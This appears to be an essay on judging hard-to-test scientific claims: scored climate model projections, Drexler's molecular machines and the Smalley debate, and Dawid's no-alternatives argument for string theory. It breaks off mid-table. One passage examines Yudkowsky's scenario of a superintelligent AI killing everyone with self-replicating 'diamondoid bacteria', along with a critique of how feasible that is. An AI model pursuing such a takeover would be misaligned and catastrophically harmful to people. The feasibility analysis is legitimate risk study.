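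*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterwards. The researchers searched for papers published before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. The other three came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The researchers scored the IPCC's 2007 projection separately because ten years of data were too few to judge it well. The scores cover only the years after each projection came out, up to 2017 at the latest, so no modeller could have tuned a model to match the data used to score it.

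### Warming per unit of forcing

A *forcing* is the amount by which an outside factor, such as added greenhouse gas or a volcanic eruption, changes the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre.

The *transient climate response* is the warming a model shows at the point when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. The oceans are still absorbing heat at that point, so this figure is smaller than the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the warming from a doubling once temperatures have settled. Real emissions do not rise so neatly, so Hausfather and colleagues calculated an implied value:

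implied transient climate response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF.

Here ΔT is the warming over some period, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activities over the same period, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, 3.7 watts per square metre. If the temperature rose by 0.5 °C while the forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the implied response would be 1.85 °C. In practice, they fitted a line to temperature against forcing and used its slope for ΔT/ΔF. For the real world, they used five temperature records, along with 1,000 estimates of past forcing because nobody knows its exact value.

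A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed values included zero. This test was applied to both the rate of warming and the implied response. It is easier to pass when the data are poor, because a wide interval is more likely to include zero. Each projection therefore also received a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the projection did no better than a forecast of no change, and negative if it did worse.

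### Hansen's Scenario B

The most famous of the 17 projections came from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. In June of that year, Hansen told the US Senate he was 99% sure that human-caused warming was already visible. The paper described three futures: Scenario A with fast-growing emissions, Scenario C with drastic cuts, and Scenario B in between, which it called "perhaps the most plausible".

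From 1988 to 2017, Scenario B warmed about 54% more than the real world did, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing. When we divide the model's implied response by the observed one, F₂ₓ cancels, which leaves

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21.

The model therefore warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. Correcting the forcing reduces the error from 54% to 21% and raises the skill score from 0.48 to 0.79. About three-fifths of the excess warming thus came from the assumed forcing, and the rest came from the model's response. The remaining 21% error is within the uncertainty of the data, so Scenario B passes the second test after failing the first.

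Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, traced the error in the forcing to particular gases. Hansen's team had guessed the growth of carbon dioxide quite well. They overestimated methane, nitrous oxide and especially CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, because they designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. To estimate what the model would have projected with the right forcing, Schmidt cut Scenario B's trend of 0.28 °C per decade by 20–30% and got 0.20–0.22, very close to the observed 0.19 or 0.21 (the figure depends on the dataset). This overcorrects slightly, because if the forcing was 20–30% too high, the trend should be divided by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22–0.23. Schmidt suggested that the model was somewhat too sensitive, and that an equilibrium sensitivity of about 3.6 °C would have fitted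 better than the model's 4.2 °C.

Scenario C's warming trend of 0.16 °C per decade was much nearer to the observed trend than Scenario B's. In a 2018 op-ed hosted by the Cato Institute, Pat Michaels and Ryan Maue, who were critics of the projection, declared Scenario C the most accurate. But Scenario C assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000, when in fact it kept rising. Its trend came close to the observed one because the scenario had far too little forcing and the model responded to forcing too strongly, and these two errors offset each other.

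### From 10 matches to 14

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for forcing, 14 were consistent. Five projections that had failed on temperature alone, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B, now passed, and one that had passed now failed. The table gives median skill scores for some of the projections, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

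| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 (0.69 to 0.99) | 0.41 (−0.26 to 0.90) |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 (0.16 to 0.25) | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.59) |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 (0.49 to 0.99) | 0.83 (0.43 to 0.98) |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 (0.01 to 0.68) | 0.81 (0.63 to 0.98) |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 (0.08 to 0.77) | 0.79 (0.41 to 0.98) |
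| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 (0.48 to 0.89) | 0.28 (−0.46 to 0.84) |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 (0.29 to 0.87) | 0.86 (0.68 to 0.99) |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 (0.15 to 0.98) | 0.76 (−0.13 to 0.98) |

Mitchell's projection was the one that dropped out. Its temperature forecast was one of the best in the set, but its model responded too strongly to forcing, probably because it ignored the time the oceans take to warm. The model also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low. The two errors cancelled, much as Kelvin's overestimate of the melting temperature had partly offset the error in his model. Adding only the missing gases would have made Mitchell's forecast worse.

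A fault in the physics of Rasool and Schneider's model made it respond far too weakly. Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, attributes this mainly to two omissions, one of which was the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider pointed out the problem himself in 1975, without needing decades of temperature data to find it, and in 1981 he published a much more accurate projection with Starley Thompson.

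The figure of 14 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The projections are not independent, since Hansen's three scenarios came from one model and several early authors took their climate sensitivity values from other people's models. Some of the matches are also weak. For example, the IPCC's 2001 projection counts as consistent on the second test, but the range for its skill score includes values that would make it worse than a forecast of no change.

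The projections from the 1970s are the most impressive. At the time, scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so extending the recent trend would have given the wrong answer. By the 1990s, a straight line drawn through the previous twenty years of temperatures would also have beaten a forecast of no change, so the later successes are weaker evidence for the physics.

### Does the correction excuse bad forecasts?

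Anyone can rescue a failed forecast by changing its inputs afterwards. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has often criticised how climate scientists judge their own forecasts, raised a version of this objection in comments on Schmidt's 2019 article. He agreed that blaming Hansen for failing to foresee emissions was pointless. But he thought that the 1988 forecast had plainly overshot, and that defenders who called every IPCC projection correct were ignoring disagreements among the projections. Schmidt also had a possible conflict of interest, since he co-wrote the 2020 evaluation and works at the institute that produced Hansen's projection.

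The main reply is that these projections were conditional from the start. Hansen did not claim to know what people would emit, so he published three scenarios, with the gas concentrations for each. A commenter on Schmidt's article compared this to a doctor who estimates a patient's cancer risk at one pack of cigarettes a day and at two. The doctor has not made a mistake if the patient then smokes a pack and a half.

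The correction also follows a fixed rule, which can lower a projection's score as well as raise it. Across the 17 projections, the median skill score rose for eight, fell for eight and stayed the same for one. The average, which also includes the 2007 projection, was 0.69 on both measures. If the method simply made old models look better, the average should have risen. Hausfather and colleagues have published their data and code, so critics can repeat the calculation.

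This reply works only if researchers can measure the inputs without using the outcome they are explaining. They can measure greenhouse gases directly, but they know much less about the cooling effect of aerosols, tiny particles that mostly come from burning fuel. The method also works only if forcing grows fairly steadily. Hansen's three scenarios used the same model, so they should have scored about the same on physics. Scenarios A and B did, but Scenario C scored only 0.28. After its forcing levelled off, the oceans were still warming in response to earlier increases, so the model seemed to warm too much for each unit of forcing.

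Even a sound correction does not help someone who relied on the original forecast. A planner who used Scenario B in 1988 to prepare for 2017 temperatures would have expected about 50% more warming than occurred, so the temperature score is the one that matters to her. A government that wants to know how much warming it could avoid by cutting emissions needs the model's response to be right. It therefore makes sense to publish both scores. Separate scores are also useful for forecasts that combine a guess about future computing power with a model of what that power can do.

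Quoting one score as if it were the other causes problems. In 2025 a US Energy Department report reproduced a graph from the supplement to the 2020 evaluation, which showed that many old projections had assumed too much carbon dioxide. Hausfather complained in Skeptical Science's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research* that the report omitted the evaluation's main result. The graph was also a poor guide to total forcing, because many early models left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

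### What a global average leaves untested

Models from before 1988 were simple calculations of the Earth's energy balance, with no winds or ocean currents. They still projected the global average temperature well, because over several decades it depends mostly on how much extra energy the planet retains. For the same reason, an accurate projection of the average is little evidence that a model can predict what will happen in a particular place.

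Models run around 2004 have matched the global temperature trend since 1970 very closely. But according to RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons*, early generations of models made Arctic sea ice "much too stable", and only later ones got its decline about right. In a 2019 review, Veronika Eyring and colleagues listed other errors that many models share, including an Amazon that is too dry and a nonexistent second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific.

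Models also have trouble with the tropical atmosphere above the surface. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Roy Spencer, a climatologist and critic of mainstream projections, compared 39 models with balloon and satellite measurements. In all 39, the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, warmed faster than it did in the measurements. The IPCC had earlier assessed, with low confidence, that most models overestimated this warming up to 2012, according to a passage from its 2021 report quoted in *Comparing AR5 to AR6* (May, 2022). The models' success at the surface still stands, but someone who needs to know about tropical rainfall or Arctic shipping would need a separate test.

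### The comparison since 2017

By January 2026, the observed trend since 1984 had risen to 0.23 °C per decade, according to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*. Scenario B's trend over the same period was 0.29 and Scenario C's was 0.15. Scenario C had been closer to the observed trend in 2017, but now Scenario B was closer. The projections had not changed, but the world had warmed quickly for several years. A verdict based on temperature alone can therefore depend heavily on the year it is made.

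In *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, December 2025), Hausfather evaluated newer generations of models. Models from around 2004 fit the whole period since 1970 but have warmed too slowly in recent decades. Models from around 2020 warmed nearly 25% too fast on average over the whole period, because some are extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, but they match the last twenty years better. Keeping only the models whose transient response falls within the IPCC's likely range improves the fit since 1970.

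Much of the better fit of the models that researchers kept is accommodation, because they derived the IPCC's range partly from observations. The fit is therefore weak evidence for those models. Lewis (2023) made a related objection to comparisons that begin in 1970, because the people who built the later models already knew about most of the warming when they tuned them. His objection does not apply to the 2020 evaluation, which scored only the years after publication.

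Temperatures rose at about 0.4 °C per decade between 2011 and 2025, but it is not yet clear whether this shows that the models responded too weakly. Hausfather considers it too early to tell. He thinks natural variation probably caused part of the warming, since the period began with a cool La Niña year and ended soon after a warm El Niño. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf tried to remove such natural influences and still found warming of about 0.35 °C per decade over the past ten years, EdexLive reported in *Global warming has accelerated since 2015, study finds*. A group of more than 70 scientists put the human-caused rate lower, at about 0.27 °C per decade, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Global warming hits 1.37°C as climate change accelerates, major report finds* (2026).

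Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) disagree with the more cautious reading. In *Beware Media Hype. It's Not the El Nino!*, they attribute the record warmth to both high climate sensitivity and an increase in forcing over the past decade. Researchers can't determine how much each contributed without knowing how much forcing has risen. One likely cause of the increase is that ships and power stations now emit less sulphur, which forms cooling aerosols. Aerosols are the part of the forcing that scientists know least well.

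## Drexler's molecular machines

In the 1980s, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that machines less than a thousandth of a millimetre across could build objects by pressing reactive molecules together at exactly chosen places. He later supported this claim with a long book of calculations. Nobody could build such a machine at the time, and nobody has since. People can confirm that a machine is possible only by building it, and failing to build it proves little. Claims of this kind therefore don't get the regular tests that climate projections get from each new year of temperature records.

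### From proteins to factories

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in an order set by the genes. He proposed that chemists learn to design new proteins and use them to build machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. That machinery could then build better machinery out of tougher materials.

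An obvious difficulty was that nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that a designer only has to find some proteins that fold reliably and can ignore the rest. By 1988, he could point out that protein design was making more progress than prediction. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, 17 years before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict most natural folds well. Drexler was right about which problem was easier, though this supports only the first step of his plan.

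He presented the idea to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", tiny robots that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Drexler's design for an assembler arm was about 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) long and 30 wide, and contained about 4 million atoms.

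Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his 1991 doctoral thesis at MIT. Its machines are made of *diamondoid*, stiff, diamond-like structures consisting mostly of carbon. They work by *mechanosynthesis*, in which a machine guides a chemical reaction by moving the reacting molecules into place. To add carbon to a surface, for example, a tool pushes a reactive carbon atom into a strained double bond. It then twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding the atom to the tool, and pulls away to break the other. By then Drexler envisioned desktop factories with conveyors and fixed arms rather than swarms of free-moving robots.

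### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called his method *exploratory engineering*, or theoretical applied science. The engineer uses well-established physics to design something that existing tools cannot make, then calculates whether it would work. Where the physics is uncertain, she assumes the worst and leaves a large safety margin. If the design still works, she has shown that technology could one day do at least that well. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, applied this method to molecular machines in *Looking Forward* and held that scientists could have analysed them forty years earlier, though not built them.

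The method explains some odd choices in *Nanosystems*, such as its design for a computer in which sliding rods block one another to represent ones and zeros. Drexler chose rods because he could calculate their behavior more reliably than that of very small electronic parts, though he did not expect future computers to use them. If a rod computer would work, then a good computer of that size is possible, and a better design would only strengthen the conclusion.

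Perry undermined Kelvin's upper limit on the Earth's age with one plausible alternative. Drexler had an easier task than Kelvin because he needed only one design that works. A fault in one design doesn't show that every other design would fail.

However, like Kelvin's wide range of ages, a safety margin covers errors in the numbers better than errors in the model. It protects against a force twice as large as expected, but it may not protect at all against an unwanted chemical reaction that the designer never considered.

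### How much does the arm shake?

One of the first worries about such a small machine is that heat makes its atoms vibrate. Drexler's treatment of this problem shows what the method can establish. The arm behaves like a spring, and heat gives it an average energy of ½*kT* for each direction in which it can bend, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. A spring of stiffness *k*ₛ displaced by a distance *x* stores an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*². Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement σ of the tip:

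σ² = *kT* / *k*ₛ.

At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. A bond between two carbon atoms is 0.154 nanometres long, more than seven times as much. The chance that at a given moment the tip has strayed sideways by more than a distance *d* is

P = exp(−*k*ₛ*d*² / 2*kT*),

which for one bond length is about one in 3 trillion.

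The arm holds a tool, which also bends. Drexler's simplest tool for pulling hydrogen atoms off a surface was long and thin, with an estimated stiffness at the tip of only 6 newtons per metre. He suggested bracing its base, which raised the estimate to 65. The arm and tool act like two springs joined end to end, so together they are softer than either one alone, with a combined stiffness given by 1/*k*ₛ = 1/*k*(arm) + 1/*k*(tool). The table shows the effect on an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. The last column assumes the machine makes 4 million placements, about enough to build one of Drexler's arms.

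| | Combined stiffness (N/m) | σ (nm) | Chance of straying a bond length | Expected errors in 4 million placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 3 trillion | about 0.000001 |
| Arm with simple tool | 3.75 | 0.033 | 1 in 50,000 | about 80 |
| Arm with braced tool | 8.7 | 0.022 | 1 in 60 billion | about 0.00007 |

Bracing the tool cuts the expected errors by a factor of about a million because the error rate depends exponentially on stiffness. It also depends exponentially on the square of the tolerated distance. If straying by half a bond length were enough to spoil a placement, the braced tool would fail about once in 500 attempts. To get back to the figure in the table, the engineer would then need to make the combination four times as stiff or cool the machine to about −200 °C.

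The calculation is a good answer to the objection that heat alone makes atomic precision impossible. It depends on simple physics, and the designer can see how much margin she has. However, it gives only the chance that the tool is in the right place. It does not show that a tool in the right place will make the intended bond and then let go.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons. Several neighbouring atoms move at once during a reaction, and he thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that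 an atom would bond to the finger holding it and might not come off.

Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter in April 2003. After more than two months without the reply Smalley had promised, Drexler (2003) claimed in *Toward closure* that Smalley had apparently already withdrawn his objection. That December, the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the open letter and three more in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

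Drexler first replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and the bonds inside each molecule would keep its other atoms in place. The fat fingers problem therefore doesn't apply to them. The sticky fingers problem is more relevant, since every tool has to release what it carries. But this is a reason to check each tool, and Drexler had designed some of his with release in mind.

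Smalley then changed his argument. He wrote that an assembler using something like an enzyme would need water, and that nothing built in water could include silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. This was a poor objection, because chemists carry out many reactions without water, and in 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had not found one scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water.

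Smalley made a much better objection in his last letter. He argued that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but mostly not the one you want. To get the right one, you have to steer many atoms along a particular path at the same time, and a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. Drexler had written that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, the designer could choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list".

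This objection applies to the machines Drexler actually proposed, and his safety margins do not resolve it. A stiffer arm makes a misplaced tool less likely, but it does not add to the list of tested reactions. Drexler pointed to the wide range of structures chemists can already make in solution and by depositing vapour on surfaces. He argued that controlling the position of molecules would prevent most side reactions by keeping them apart until they were meant to meet. That is plausible, but it is no substitute for a list of tested reactions. He also wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", which would be stronger evidence if more chemists had examined it closely.

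Both men had concerns beyond chemistry. Smalley was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology and feared that stories about runaway robots would endanger it. He ended his last letter by accusing Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". Drexler argued that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect be disarming itself. Readers could reasonably have thought Drexler won the exchange, because two of Smalley's main objections failed, but rebutting weak objections does little to show that the machines would work.

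### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, provided part of one. Congress had asked it whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures, could be used for manufacturing. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that it could, for materials and devices of moderate complexity. The council's committee then chose to consider the wider question of systems that could build complex products with molecular precision.

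The committee identified no error in Drexler's physics and noted that his arguments used accepted science. But it had trouble judging his ideas because many of the key steps had never been demonstrated. It placed the work in a tradition of visionary engineering that included Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on travelling into space by rocket, which turned out to be right, and studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

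The committee concluded that the speed, error rates, energy efficiency and range of reactions such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and neither could the best route to them. A model might show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that linked to the abstract models and guided the long-term vision. In Laudan's terms, it thought the proposal was worth pursuing but not yet ready to be accepted.

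This was a sensible position, partly because the predicted number of mistakes in the table above changes by a factor of a million when one part becomes stiffer. Even if a calculation that sensitive is correct, we may learn little from it about a machine whose parts nobody has measured. The recommendation also meant that critics and supporters could both accept a working reaction as progress.

### Moving atoms one at a time

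Experimenters had already moved single atoms with scanning probe microscopes, which bring a sharp tip to within about a nanometre of a surface. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on nickel. But xenon hardly bonds to anything, so he had to cool the surface to about 4 degrees above absolute zero to keep the atoms from drifting.

Making and breaking strong bonds is much closer to what Drexler had in mind. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used current from a probe tip to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a single microscope to strip the iodine from two molecules of iodobenzene and join the remaining pieces. Both experiments relied largely on electric current. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface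 with a probe and put others back. Phoenix (2005) drew attention to their experiment in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, an advocate's paper that he had first presented to the National Research Council's committee. The experiment is good evidence against the strong version of the sticky fingers problem, because the tip both picked up atoms and let go of them.

Building diamond has been harder. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, won a five-year British government grant to test proposals that Freitas and Merkle had worked out by computer, but his group did most of its successful work on silicon. In 2011 the group reported flipping pairs of silicon atoms back and forth just by pushing on them. This was a mechanically controlled change in a strong bond, but it did not build anything.

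One of the main practical problems is that experimenters often don't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In 2025 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies described a way round this. They fixed specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and used them both to image the tip and to react with it. One of the molecules, which repeatedly pulled hydrogen atoms off the tip, ended in a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms, much like the hydrogen tool in *Nanosystems*. The experiment therefore tested a step that Drexler had described more than thirty years earlier.

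This is still a long way from manufacturing. A probe that placed one atom a minute without stopping would take more than seven years to place 4 million. Drexler thought his machines could perform about a million steps a second, and at that rate the same placements would take four seconds.

### Possible, reachable, soon

Drexler's proposal makes several claims, some much stronger than others, and the most basic one has the best evidence. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things, and the probe experiments show that a mechanical device can choose where a strong bond forms, so it is reasonable to believe that mechanosynthesis is possible in principle. It is plausible that a desktop factory could run on it quickly and with almost no errors, but nobody has shown this.

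Some objections to the factory also concern the material. The physicist Richard Jones pointed out that the surface of a very small diamond crystal tends to rearrange itself into graphite, which would ruin a bearing or a gear. Surfaces capped with hydrogen can be stable, though. Adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond and covered in hydrogen, survives melting at 270 °C. Stability therefore depends on the part, and designers would have to check thousands of parts. Other critics have repeated Smalley's mistake. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post, lists as the first obstacle to self-replicating robots that such small machines could not keep one spot hot enough to melt material, but mechanosynthesis does not require melting.

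Building such a factory from present technology is a separate problem, because the tools for making diamondoid parts are themselves diamondoid, and the first ones must be made another way. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler worked backwards from the finished factory to simpler machines that operate in liquids, and from those to building blocks that assemble themselves. Protein designers and chemists who fold DNA into shapes have made real progress on the early steps, but the middle steps are still mostly missing. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion of Jones's criticisms, one commenter noted that Drexler often wrote approvingly about such work, so he and Jones may have disagreed less about what to do next than about where it would lead.

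There has never been much evidence that the factory would come soon. In *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, the Foresight Institute called the timetable unpredictable and mentioned ten, fifty and a hundred years as possibilities. Kurzweil (2003) was bolder. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, he predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease and clean up the environment. With three years of the decade left, it is doing none of these things. For a related technology, mass-produced chips, the National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features kept halving every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. But the committee warned that nobody could predict whether the trend would continue.

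### Diamondoid bacteria

The question of timing came up again because of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for decades about the dangers of AI, suggested that a system far more intelligent than people might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal drew on Moriarty's answers about the experiments and judged it very unlikely that an AI could invent and build such machines quickly and in secret. He said he was not a specialist in mechanosynthesis, though he worked on simulations at a similar scale.

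One critic called the argument beside the point because it did not settle whether AI is dangerous. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the essay, titotal replied that he had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole and had examined only one proposed weapon. He added that the history of the research, its technical difficulties and the likely help from machine learning were relevant to whether that weapon was feasible. He was right about this, because someone who uses a particular technology to make a danger vivid should expect people to check the technology.

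Defenders of the scenario have a better reply, which treats diamondoid machines as a lower bound on what is possible, in the manner of exploratory engineering. If matter can be arranged into something much tougher than living cells, then a sufficiently intelligent system could do at least that much harm, and perhaps more by a method nobody has thought of. This is a fair argument about what is possible, but it doesn't show how quickly such machines could be made. For that, defenders need to show how much of the slow laboratory work an AI could replace with calculation. The designs in *Nanosystems* cannot settle this, because Drexler deliberately left out most of what builders would have to learn by experiment.

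## String theory and the argument from lack of alternatives

Chemists can already test some steps of Drexler's plan, though nobody can build his factory. Physicists have had no comparable test of string theory, which began in 1968 and is still the most popular candidate for a single theory of all matter and forces. Its supporters rely heavily on arguments about how the theory developed and whether it has any serious rivals. The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to work out how strongly such arguments support a theory.

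### Strings and the energy needed to see them

String theorists propose that electrons, quarks and other apparently pointlike particles are tiny vibrating strings, and that different vibrations appear to us as different particles. One vibration of a closed loop would be the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. The theory is attractive because it avoids the infinite, meaningless answers that the usual methods of quantum mechanics give for gravity at very high energies. It does this by spreading a collision over a small region instead of concentrating it at a point. The mathematics requires ten dimensions, so six of them would have to be curled up too small to notice.

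Strings would typically be about 10⁻³³ centimetres long. To see detail of size ℓ, a collider needs an energy of roughly

E = ħc / ℓ,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For ℓ = 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm, this is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, or 10¹⁹ times the energy in a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva reaches 13,600 GeV, so it falls short by a factor of almost a million billion. DeMont, Faraggi and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Particle Physics Priorities 2025*, ask for a collider about four times as powerful, mainly to study the Higgs boson. According to Caltech's *String Theory Emerges from "Almost Nothing"*, testing strings directly would take a collider the size of a galaxy.

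Critics often complain that string theory predicts nothing. *Particle physics* (2025), a physicist's personal view of the field, objects that it "never made any unambiguous prediction". In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) reply in effect that it makes a very sharp one, a series of heavy, fast-spinning particles. But those particles would probably appear only near the energy just calculated. At energies physicists can reach, the theory predicts very little, because the six extra dimensions can curl up in at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways. Each would produce a universe with different properties, as Wolchover (2026) explains in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*

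### Dawid's three arguments

In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), Dawid identified three arguments that lead physicists to trust a theory they cannot test:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have looked hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- **Unexpected explanatory coherence.** A theory built to explain one thing turns out to explain something else as well.
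- **Meta-induction.** Earlier theories in the same research tradition, which scientists trusted for similar reasons, later passed their tests.

He calls the support they give *non-empirical confirmation*. The name is a little misleading, because the evidence still comes from observation, but of the research process rather than the things the theory describes. "Confirmation" here means only that the evidence makes the theory more probable, perhaps by very little.

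String theory has turned out to be unexpectedly coherent in several ways. Physicists first developed it to describe hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons. In 1974 John Schwarz and Joël Scherk realised that it also contained gravity. Schwarz told Caltech that they had "no prior interest" in gravity. Ten years later, Schwarz and Michael Green showed that a kind of mathematical inconsistency that threatens many particle theories cancels out in string theory. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used strings to calculate the entropy of a model black hole, and their answer matched the formula Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived by other means in the 1970s.

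Nobody designed string theory to get these results, so by Worrall's standard they count in its favour. The gravity result is the most impressive because we observe gravity. The black-hole result is weaker because nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so the calculation only shows that two pieces of theory agree.

The Higgs boson is the best example of meta-induction. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that some version of the Higgs mechanism was the only possible explanation for their data, though they had little confidence in any specific version. Physicists found the particle at the LHC in 2012.

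*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes Dawid and Siska De Baerdemaeker as saying that at least two of the three arguments must work together. The mathematics of the no-alternatives argument shows why it is not enough on its own.

### A failed search as evidence

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, use four variables:

- *T* means that the theory is empirically adequate, or consistent with all past and future observations.
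- *Y* is the number of possible rivals that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions for some set of future experiments.
- *F* means that scientists have not found a rival.
- *D* is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers the scientists' ability and resources.

*F* can support *T* only indirectly, through *Y*, because string theory implies nothing about which ideas physicists will think of. If few rivals exist, a search is more likely to find none, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to be adequate.

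The argument makes two independence assumptions. Someone who already knew how many rivals exist would learn nothing more about *T* from the failed search, so *T* and *F* are independent given *Y*. The difficulty *D* is also independent of *Y*. The other assumptions are that extra rivals never make a failed search or an adequate theory more likely, that greater difficulty never makes a failed search less likely, and that for at least two possible values of *Y*, the smaller one makes both *F* and *T* strictly more likely. It then follows that

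P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*).

To see why, let *yᵢ* be the probability that there are *i* rivals. Let *tᵢ* be the probability that the theory is adequate in that case, and *fᵢ* the probability that the search fails, averaged over levels of difficulty. Then

P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*)P(*F*) = Σ *yᵢyₖ*(*tᵢ* − *tₖ*)(*fᵢ* − *fₖ*),

where the sum runs over all pairs with *i* smaller than *k*. Neither bracket is ever negative, and for at least one pair both are positive, so the whole sum is positive. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many rivals, provided she is not certain of it.

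Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that this begs the question, because it could not convince an empiricist who did not already accept non-empirical confirmation. Still, the proof shows that such an empiricist must reject one of its assumptions, and most of them are hard to reject. The independence of *D* and *Y* is the most doubtful, because very strict requirements may both make a problem hard and leave it with few solutions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem to address this assumption.

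### How much does belief rise?

The theorem does not say how large the increase is. Suppose that few rivals exist with probability 0.3 and many with probability 0.7. The theory is true (strictly, empirically adequate) with probability 0.5 if there are few rivals and 0.1 if there are many. Before any search, its probability is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

Now suppose that a search finds no rival with probability 0.9 if there are few and 0.3 if there are many. It finds none. The probability that few exist rises to

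(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5625,

and the probability of the theory rises to 0.5625 × 0.5 + 0.4375 × 0.1, or about 0.33. If the search was so poor that it would have found nothing with probability 0.8 even if there were many rivals, the same calculation gives only 0.23.

| What scientists learn | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.22 |
| A poor search finds no rival | 0.23 |
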